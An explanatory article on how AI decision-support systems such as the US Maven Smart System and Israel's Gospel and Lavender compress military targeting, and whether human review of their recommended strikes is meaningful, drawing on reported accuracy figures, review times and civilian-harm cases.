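# Decision compression in military AI targeting, and whether human review of machine-recommended targets is real

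## What decision compression means and how a strike is normally approved

Decision compression is the shortening of the time military staff take to plan, review and approve a strike. Armed forces have sought this speed for decades, mostly through better sensors, radios and aircraft. More recently they have added artificial intelligence software that sorts satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations, then recommends people, objects or places to attack. When a person must still approve a strike before anyone fires, militaries say there is a human in the loop. The dispute is over how much of a check that approval provides. A reviewer who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to identify a wrong recommendation and stop it is only rubber-stamping it.

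The phrase "decision compression" reached newspaper readers through the Guardian's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026), published on 3 March, the fourth day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The article reported a fear that military and legal experts would merely approve strike plans drawn up by software. The technology ethicist David Leslie said that reviewers have less time to judge what the machine proposes. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who has written a book on military lawyers, told the Guardian that AI now recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". Angelo (2026) repeats the remark in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*. Taken literally, Jones's remark describes only the speed of the recommendation, and the trouble starts because reviewers still think no faster than before.

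Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) that faster decisions let more attacks follow one another in quick succession, or go ahead before better information about the target arrives. Civilians then face more attacks, some before anyone has noticed they are there.

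### The kill chain

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result the kill chain. The usual American version grew out of a speech. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The steps run as follows:

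1. Find: analysts pick out a possible target in imagery, intercepted signals or reports from people on the ground.
2. Fix: they establish exactly where it is, for instance by comparing a new picture with older ones that contain landmarks of known position.
3. Track: they keep watch on it until somebody strikes it or decides against a strike.
4. Target: staff weigh the target's value, choose a weapon and an aircraft to carry it, and obtain a decision.
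5. Engage: a crew or a drone operator releases the weapon.
6. Assess: analysts study video and later imagery to learn what the weapon hit. After the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, experts had to visit the sites in person to tell destroyed Serb vehicles from decoys.

Each step in the chain depends on the ones before it, so in principle a person at any of the first four steps can prevent a strike. This dependence also carries mistakes forward. If an analyst mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier at the first step, the people at later steps will locate, follow and attack the bus, even if they do their own work correctly, unless someone rechecks the identification.

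### What the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander do

US forces use deliberate targeting for targets planned in advance and dynamic targeting for targets that turn up during operations. The six steps above mainly describe dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting follows a longer planning cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases, from setting out the commander's objectives to assessing the damage.

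In deliberate targeting, the analyst has time to start from a whole enemy system, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, and narrow it to a particular radar or pumping station. An electronic folder on each candidate target records what the object does, why it matters to the enemy and which points a weapon should hit. If the commander thinks there is a high risk of mistaking the object's function, or that it may also have a civilian use, he can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs advised against requiring vetting for every target, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. The US military was therefore already limiting this extra review before any AI system was nominating targets at scale.

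A validation board then checks the candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Trained and certified staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm from the strike. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools, and staff are supposed to update it continuously.

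The legal adviser, in US forces a judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on whether a strike would comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and any agreements with host countries. The commander makes the decision, but the United States says its doctrine requires legal staff to review targets, along with intelligence and operations staff. It gave this as its reason for declining to have a gender adviser review targets, in a reservation printed in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

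The commander sets the objectives and priorities at the start, approves the ranked list of targets, and bears final responsibility for validating them, though he can delegate approval and validation to subordinates. Several people with different training have handled each target before the list reaches him. Most of the protection in deliberate targeting comes from this division of work, because no single reviewer has to catch everything.

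Dynamic targeting does the same work within the current day's operations, sometimes in minutes. Some of these targets are already on a list and have suddenly become reachable. Others are unexpected and have no folder. The Joint Chiefs held that the same general standards of diligence apply, but accepted that "due to dynamic targeting's compressed timeline" staff may know such a target in less detail before the strike. Under their test, someone must quickly judge whether there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

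The order of checks changes too. Commenting on an older edition of the alliance's doctrine, Italy noted that in dynamic targeting, positive identification of the target comes at the "fix" step (NATO, 2016). The target's identity is therefore confirmed while the operation is already running, and a legal adviser consulted at that stage has less information than in deliberate targeting. For the most urgent targets, such as an enemy leader whose location has just been reported, only the overall commander may validate the target, and in doing so accepts a higher risk of error or loss.

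### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in a dedicated United Nations forum in Geneva for years, but decision support has drawn comparable attention only since reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. US forces use the Palantir-built Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. It is a decision-support system, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as one.

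Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in a single phase of targeting, the execution of the mission, while decision-support systems can be used in several. These systems can nominate and rank targets, suggest a munition, alert an operator that a person's phone has reached a given address, or estimate damage afterwards. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it, so the outcome depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

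That difference is smaller in practice than on paper. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, can be set to a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire on a target the system has selected, or an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that if operators passively approve whatever appears on the screen, a decision-support system effectively works as an autonomous weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar point about autonomous systems that a human merely supervises. It blames short decision windows and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants) for turning that supervision into rubber-stamping.

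The label still has legal consequences. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful before using them. This duty plainly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not yet settled whether it also covers software that only advises.

### How militaries shortened the chain before AI

In the Second World War, weeks or months could pass between photographing a site from the air and finishing the intelligence package for a bomber crew, according to Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. That was fast enough for fixed targets such as factories and bridges, but too slow in 1991, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers in the desert and drove off before US aircraft could find them. Marzolf, in *Time-Critical Targeting*, found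 the same problem in the 1999 campaign over Kosovo. By then, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could send pictures to analysts in California, who forwarded them to a command centre in Italy. The whole process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes. But more than a dozen allied nations voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

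The US Air Force aimed to hit mobile targets in under ten minutes. Data links helped. In training flights after Kosovo, British Harrier pilots who took directions by voice needed about ten minutes to locate a target, while F-16 pilots who received the details electronically found and attacked theirs in less than one minute. In Afghanistan, a B-52 struck Taliban troops in 19 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002). Arming the Predator removed the wait for an aircraft, since the drone tracking the target could also fire, and in November 2002 the CIA used one to kill al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts how a B-1 bombed a Baghdad neighbourhood on 7 April 2003, about an hour after a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein there. The speed of the strike did not make the tip more accurate, and US soldiers captured Saddam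 alive that December.

### The case that faster analysis helps judgment

Enthusiasm for automating part of the decision also predates today's AI. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, imagined a program that would work out the best mix of aircraft and weapons to about 90 per cent certainty and then prompt the planner with "Do you want to do this or not?" Critics of AI targeting would see the planner's approval as a rubber stamp, but Jumper thought the program would free commanders from the drudgery of sitting through verbal descriptions of a plan, so they could instead judge whether it used the force well.

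Militaries make much the same case now. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said of the Iran campaign that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, so that leaders can "cut through the noise" and make better and faster decisions. Prerana Joshi of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the Guardian that quicker synthesis of data helps decision-makers. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report proponents' claim that faster processing and pattern recognition could also reduce human error and limit civilian harm. Blanchard and Bruun mention one way to do this, using software that maps critical infrastructure to improve collateral damage estimates. They also grant that users who no longer have to go through raw intelligence by hand have an opportunity for higher-order thinking.

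The argument that faster analysis leaves more time for review is strongest for dynamic targets. Suppose a missile launcher will stay in the open for ten minutes. If analysts need nine minutes to find and fix it, one minute remains for everyone else. If software finds it in one minute, the lawyer and the commander could have most of the remaining nine.

But somebody has to choose to use the saved time that way. Imagine ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day, for a total of 6,000 minutes. With 50 nominations a day, each nomination gets two hours of one person's attention. If software raises the number to 1,000 and the staff stays the same, each gets six minutes. The review time depends on how many targets the commander wants and how many reviewers he keeps, and the software doesn't dictate either choice. In its AI strategy, which Jones and Kinsella quote, the US Department of Defense writes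 that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", which suggests that the prevailing preference is for speed.

### Five questions for judging a review

Whether a human review is real depends on details that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out. Five questions cover most of these details.

1. Did the reviewer have time? The useful figure is minutes per target, along with who set the limit and why. An enemy launcher about to drive away imposes a deadline that nobody on the reviewing side chose. A quota of strikes is a deadline that commanders impose on themselves, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects deliberate compression as an excuse for missing precautions.

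2. Did the reviewer have information independent of the machine? Decision-support systems filter and arrange what their users see, which is the point of them. A reviewer who looks only at the evidence the system has assembled is checking the system against itself. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through, illustrates the problem: an analyst can see an intercepted message in the original but cannot read the dialect, the duty translator is unavailable, and the automated translation has to do.

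3. Did the reviewer have the skill to judge it? Reading a drone feed or a phone record takes training. So does knowing how a given model tends to fail, especially when its workings are opaque and its errors look just like its successes.

4. Did the reviewer have the authority to refuse? In US doctrine the answer varies by role. A commander can say no. A legal adviser can advise against a strike, and the agencies that vet a target can raise doubts, but their responses do not restrict the commander's power to attack it. Refusal also has a price. The Joint Chiefs warned commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective, and Jumper complained in 2000 that late vetoes caused "an enormous amount of anxiety" among those flying the mission.

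5. Is there a record of refusing? CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from a Canadian research institute, calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can examine. Such a record would show how often reviewers turned a recommendation down and on what grounds. The rate alone settles little, because a very accurate machine would earn few refusals and so would a very docile staff. To tell them apart, an investigator also needs the reasons, and a count of the machine's errors that does not come from the people who approved its targets.

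## The Maven Smart System and the US Army's twenty-person targeting cell

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a US Defense Department effort to have computers search drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google supplied some of the early software but let its contract lapse after employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir became the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System, which shows the computers' findings on a digital map and lets staff choose targets and order strikes from the same screen. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, began testing it for targeting in 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that every US combatant command had licences for the system by early 2026. US forces also used Maven, which included Anthropic's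 language model Claude, in that year's war on Iran.

### How a target moves through Maven

The Pentagon keeps much of the system secret, but it has shown parts of it in public demonstrations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, combines these with Palantir documents and with the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which a targeting officer at the corps wrote in 2023, describes the work from the user's side. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

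1. Collecting data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources, and the number has grown since. The system takes in drone video, satellite photographs, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

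2. Detecting objects. Computer-vision models scan the images for things that look like missile launchers, towed guns, radars or ships, and draw a yellow box around each. An analyst sees the box and the picture beneath it, and accepts or rejects the detection. Developers use these answers to improve the models.

3. Sharing the map. Maven posts detections on a live map as soon as an algorithm has processed the image. Imagery analysts and the artillery's intelligence officer see them at the same moment, apparently before anyone has vetted them. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

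4. Nominating targets. Staff compare a detection with three documents that the commander approved earlier: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards for how good the information must be, and a table of what to attack, when and how. They send the detections that pass to a page named Target Workbench and rank them.

5. Pairing weapon and target. An algorithm proposes aircraft, missiles or guns and ranks them. The user sees the time to strike, the distance and the fuel each option needs, and picks one.

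6. Passing the order. Once a human approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own fire-control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. It can also send the target's position to an air operations centre. Staff then watch the result on the same screen.

People have decisions to make at steps 2, 4, 5 and 6, but they look at different things. The analyst at step 2 judges a picture. The staff at step 4 mostly judge whether the detection fits criteria that the commander set in advance. This is efficient if the yellow box really contains a launcher, but the criteria will not reveal that it contains a lorry carrying pipes. Neither CSIS nor the corps's officer shows when a legal adviser looks at the target, or what is on the adviser's screen at the time.

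Manson gave another count to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said that in 2023 and 2024, the people developing Maven described a decision loop with humans at six points. Computers were replacing the humans at three of these points, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. A human still made the final decision to strike. But each time a computer replaces a human, there is one fewer human check on a target before it reaches the commander. More then depends on the commander's approval, even though the rules for giving it are the same.

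In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), he was an artillery targeter who had started out sceptical, and he had little information about why the machine had flagged each object. His recollection doesn't show that he accepted anything he should have rejected. A trained targeter can confirm a tank in an open field in a second or two. If the image is blurred or the vehicle is half hidden, though, the box marking the object shows him where to look without explaining why it was flagged. A confidence score may not help him either, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence.

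Maven can make some checks easier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how planners of air campaigns have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different headquarters. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, someone working from an old copy can still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared record would prevent that mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also worry that officers will stop double-checking because they assume the software has already done it, and that leaders who see data move in seconds will allow less time and fewer people for judgment.

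### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which concluded that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had shown it could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco says the 2003 cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps, a formal partner in the project, shared data from Maven.

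Probasco gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, so it is hard to tell what "match" means here. She explains that details of a system in operational use are not appropriate to publish. Her evidence comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In January 2023, the corps used Maven to send targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, while a B-52 dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. These exercises test whether a cell can find a piece of equipment and strike it. The staff in 2003 also had to work out who else was near their targets, in a country of about 25 million people.

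The headcounts may not cover the same work, either. Probasco doesn't break down what the 2,000 did, and the 20 had uncounted help. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and company engineers sat with the soldiers during exercises to teach them the system and collect complaints. Some of the old labour disappeared, and some moved to people who do their work before the fighting starts.

The effect of the staff reduction on human review depends on which jobs Maven replaced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Replacing those people would not have weakened the check on each target, but replacing the second and third analysts to look at an image would have weakened it considerably. A timing from the exercises suggests that Maven at least partly replaced the manual transfer work. In an early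 test, an algorithm found an inflatable tank at the corps's base, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. That "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, and the corps later cut it to under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. Presumably nobody spent those 12 hours reviewing the target.

The claim has grown stronger over time. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the small cell could match the large one. By 2026, she and Mikolic-Torreira were using "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for other military tasks, such as ammunition supply. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth went further and said the 20 had outperformed the older cell, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. At the time, Whitworth headed the National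 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models.

Small teams have also used Maven on operations. The Kentucky National Guard describes a five-person artillery element that worked beside a Maven field representative at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. It says that positive identification remains a top priority in targeting, and that Maven speeds up the intelligence analyst's job without replacing it. This is the military's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the team rejected what Maven showed it.

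### One thousand decisions an hour

Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to use Maven to reach a new goal of having firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. A decision here means choosing or dismissing a target, so the 1,000 includes dismissed targets.

The corps held regular exercises named after the goal. In the June 2023 exercise, organisers injected thousands of detections into one area to stress the analysts. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency recorded the results to improve future models and plan what imagery to collect. The corps's targeting officer describes the exercise as a test of whether the corps's data was ready, and doesn't say how many decisions an hour the analysts made or how many were right. Airwars reports that in 2025 Whitworth described 1,000 decisions an hour as something Maven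 could already do. But he used Probasco's phrase, "choosing and dismissing targets", so he may have been repeating the goal.

At 1,000 decisions an hour, one is made every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people work in parallel, each person has an average of 72 seconds per decision.

The 3.6 seconds is the average interval between finished decisions, and neither figure is a measured review time. Several people can review different targets at once, so each review can take longer than the interval. The interval would be the time available for each review only if one person had to approve all 1,000 targets. A commander who saw only the 100 targets that his staff had not dismissed would have 36 seconds for each.

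The 72-second average assumes that all 20 people do nothing except review targets, and that each target gets a single reviewer. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review it, they have an average of 24 seconds apiece. Reviewers would also spend less time on easy targets than on hard ones. If 900 of the 1,000 detections are easy and take ten seconds each, they use 9,000 seconds and leave 63,000 for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes for each hard case. The calculation also combines figures for different groups, because Probasco links the 1,000 decisions to "firing units" and the 20 people to one corps's targeting cell. Nobody has reported that those 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour.

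Reported rates are lower than the goal. In 2022 the corps used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian forces by sharing what it called points of interest. On its record day it shared 267, according to Kraus, or about 11 an hour. Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. The larger number is about 208 an hour, a fifth of the goal, and "process" could mean anything from drawing a box to approving a strike.

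The corps allowed more time for some targets. In the January 2023 exercise, it showed it could complete the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process, which sends sensitive targets to higher authority, within two hours. That is 2,000 times as long as 3.6 seconds. Having both a fast and a slow process can be sensible, but someone has to recognise that a target is sensitive before it enters the slow one. If the first analyst sees only a vehicle outlined on the screen and misses the clinic behind it, the target may never reach the people with time to consider it.

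### How well Maven recognised objects

In an often repeated comparison, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The figures come from "AI Warfare Is Already Here", which Manson published in Bloomberg Businessweek in February 2024 after visiting the corps. They describe models now nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. CSIS writes that Maven's performance "has improved dramatically" since 2024 but gives no accuracy rate, and no newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public. Airwars wrote in March 2026 that accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, but did not say when this was measured.

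Even for 2024, the 60 per cent is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of real tanks that Maven found, Maven missed 40 in every 100, and the number of false detections is unknown. If it is the share of detections that were correct, 400 in every 1,000 were wrong, and reviewers who caught 84 per cent of those would still let 64 through. Later checks might stop some of them. The share of false detections matters most for a civilian near a wrongly marked vehicle, and Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect during its first deployment, in Somalia.

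Manson told Hendrix that the algorithm judged each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off, and the special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the software. They later returned to it, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. In the XVIII Airborne Corps, Probasco found, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy decline, and soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made a model worse worked with the developers to fix it. This is the best evidence in Maven's history that users could refuse to rely on the software when they had learned how it failed and had an engineer to call.

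Most people who use Maven today did not help to build it. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users in 2026, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. The U.S. Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to its publication *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training and education*. Many of these users will have other training in intelligence or artillery, and many will never review a target. Eight hours is enough to learn the screens but probably too little to learn what a model gets wrong in snow, in sand or under trees, which the corps's soldiers learned over several years of exercises.

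### The February 2024 strikes and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. According to Airwars, no US official had said this publicly about particular strikes before.

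One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that he had to identify the remains and that the family needed two days to gather them. In a letter dated 29 January 2025, the US Defense Department offered condolences but did not explain the strike. The family says it received no compensation from the US military.

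The official record of the deaths is unclear. In a report on 31 December 2024, the US-led coalition admitted killing two civilians but did not distinguish the strike in Iraq from another in Syria on the same day, as Airwars noted in an earlier assessment. In a 2025 review, the Defense Department acknowledged one civilian casualty and said officials had contacted the victim's family.

When Airwars and the newspaper The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. The spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The first answer is weaker than it sounds, because investigators would find no indication of AI if they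 didn't ask about the software. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

The case therefore doesn't establish that Maven caused al-Rawi's death. An algorithm may have flagged the car, or analysts may have found it by other means. The car may also have been the right target. If so, the mistake was failing to see or allow for a young man standing beside it, and better image recognition of vehicles would not have saved him. A different person should have stopped the strike under each explanation, and outsiders can't tell from the military's answers which one is correct.

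Manson told Hendrix that people had defended Maven to her by arguing that it tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace a decision back through the system and hold someone responsible. If Maven kept such a trail in February 2024, Central Command could have looked up whether a detection led to the strike on that car, but two years later its spokesperson still could not say whether one had.

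## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has not opened its targeting software to outside inspection, but some of the intelligence officers who used it in the Gaza war have described how they reviewed its recommendations. The public has seen Maven's screens but has heard little from the people who approve strikes with them. The Israeli officers spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist based in Jerusalem, during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham published two investigations in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. The first, in November 2023, covered the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. The second, in April 2024, covered Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The IDF rejects the central claims about how its officers used these systems.

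### How the Gospel's recommendations became strikes

In the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value after about three weeks, according to intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. In 2019 the IDF set up a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a stock of targets before the next war. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, they work from drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance data, open sources, and records of how individuals and groups move. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches this material and recommends places to strike.

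Outsiders know little about how the software chooses targets. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, gives a hypothetical example. If many reports on one militant mention the same address, the software might suggest that address to anyone interested in him. Elliott thinks that in Gaza the address would probably be the militant's family home.

A human analyst then vets the recommendation. If it passes, it enters a "target bank", according to an Israeli intelligence official whose account The Jerusalem Post relayed from the Washington Post. Ynetnews reports that senior officers give the final approval for each entry. The file on a private house states how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, and commanders used that number to decide which files to act on. One source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act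 on every file that predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. One former officer said a person would look over each target again before the attack, but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that it had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 fighting. It isn't clear how many of the 15,000 came from the Gospel. According to NPR, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 did, far fewer than one would expect from Kochavi's daily figure.

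A reviewer could also confirm everything the Gospel proposed and still prevent very little. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed were what the IDF calls power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such strikes said the purpose was to make civilians pressure Hamas. One former intelligence official said every building in Gaza has "something of Hamas in it". If so, a reviewer who asks whether Hamas uses a tower will nearly always correctly answer yes. Checking the software's facts won't settle whether one office justifies destroying the whole tower, which is a question of proportionality, the legal rule against excessive civilian harm. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said all the attacks had a legitimate military target.

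### How Lavender's scores became strikes

According to Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, before this war the IDF bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Officers had to cross-check each man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there, all by hand. After 7 October the IDF decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, most of them supplied by the Lavender system.

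Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the software probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with people the military already suspects of membership. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and undiscovered members. The algorithm identifies traits that distinguish the suspects, then gives other people higher scores the more of those traits they share. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, listed some possible traits in a 2021 book about such a machine. They included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often, though civilians under bombardment also change phones and addresses.

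This technique depends on the known members being typical of the unknown ones, which is doubtful here. B., a senior officer among Abraham's sources, said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people it now wanted to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, and he worried that a model trained on their communications would pick out more civilians.

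From Abraham's interviews, a name became a strike roughly as follows:

1. Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100.
2. Officers set a cut-off, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they lowered it.
3. An officer checked that the person was a man, for instance by listening to his voice.
4. Software linked the man to a family home. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked him and alerted an officer when he entered it.
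5. A further program estimated how many civilians were in the house, and officers compared the number with the limit then in force.
6. Aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. Three sources said that for junior men the air force used only unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones.

Officers had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the army approved Lavender's sweeping use on that basis. Officers no longer had to ask why the machine had picked someone or examine the underlying intelligence. The army also stopped checking afterwards whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, so nobody was collecting the information needed to tell whether the 90 per cent figure was still accurate.

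### How many officers support each claim

Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community for the Gospel article, some of whom had left before this war. For the Lavender article, he interviewed six intelligence officers who had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets, though not every officer spoke to every claim.

| Claim about Lavender | Support in Abraham's article |
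|---|---|
| It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One officer, apparently B. |
| The only required check was that the target was a man | "Sources", number not given |
| About 10 per cent of the people marked were errors | "Sources", number not given |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers |
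| The army bombed a house when the target was not inside | Three officers, on one incident they witnessed |

The 20-second figure is the most quoted in the debate over AI targeting, but it has the weakest support. B. was describing his own habit when he said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He also said that he did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Colleagues may have taken more or less time. The claim about what officers checked has wider support and matters more.

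Nobody outside the IDF has published the list of names, the cut-off scores, the sample behind the 90 per cent, or how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF has a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when or where officers used any of these systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the software.

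### What a 20-second check could catch

Multiplying 37,000 names by 20 seconds per review gives only an illustrative total, since nobody has reported that officers reviewed every name or that each review took exactly 20 seconds.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in two long days. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,170 hours, which 50 officers working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks. The targeting directorate had hundreds of people, though they had other work to do, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't fully explain such a short check. Another officer gave a different reason, saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

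If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Suppose that one in ten of those people was a woman. An officer who checked only each person's sex would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 that did not belong. Spending two hours on each name would not change that result unless the officer also checked something else.

Abraham's sources said the people usually mistaken for militants were police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. B. said most errors arose because another man, such as a son, a brother or a stranger, now had the target's phone. An officer listening to the line would notice if the phone had passed to the target's wife, but not to his brother. To detect the second case, the officer would have needed something to compare the voice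 with, or a second source on the target's location.

The 90 per cent accuracy figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 names could be wrong. Lowering the cut-off would probably raise the share of errors, and B. said that when officers lowered it, the machine began to bring up police and civil defence staff. The check covered whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but may not have covered whether they still had the phone the air force tracked to find them.

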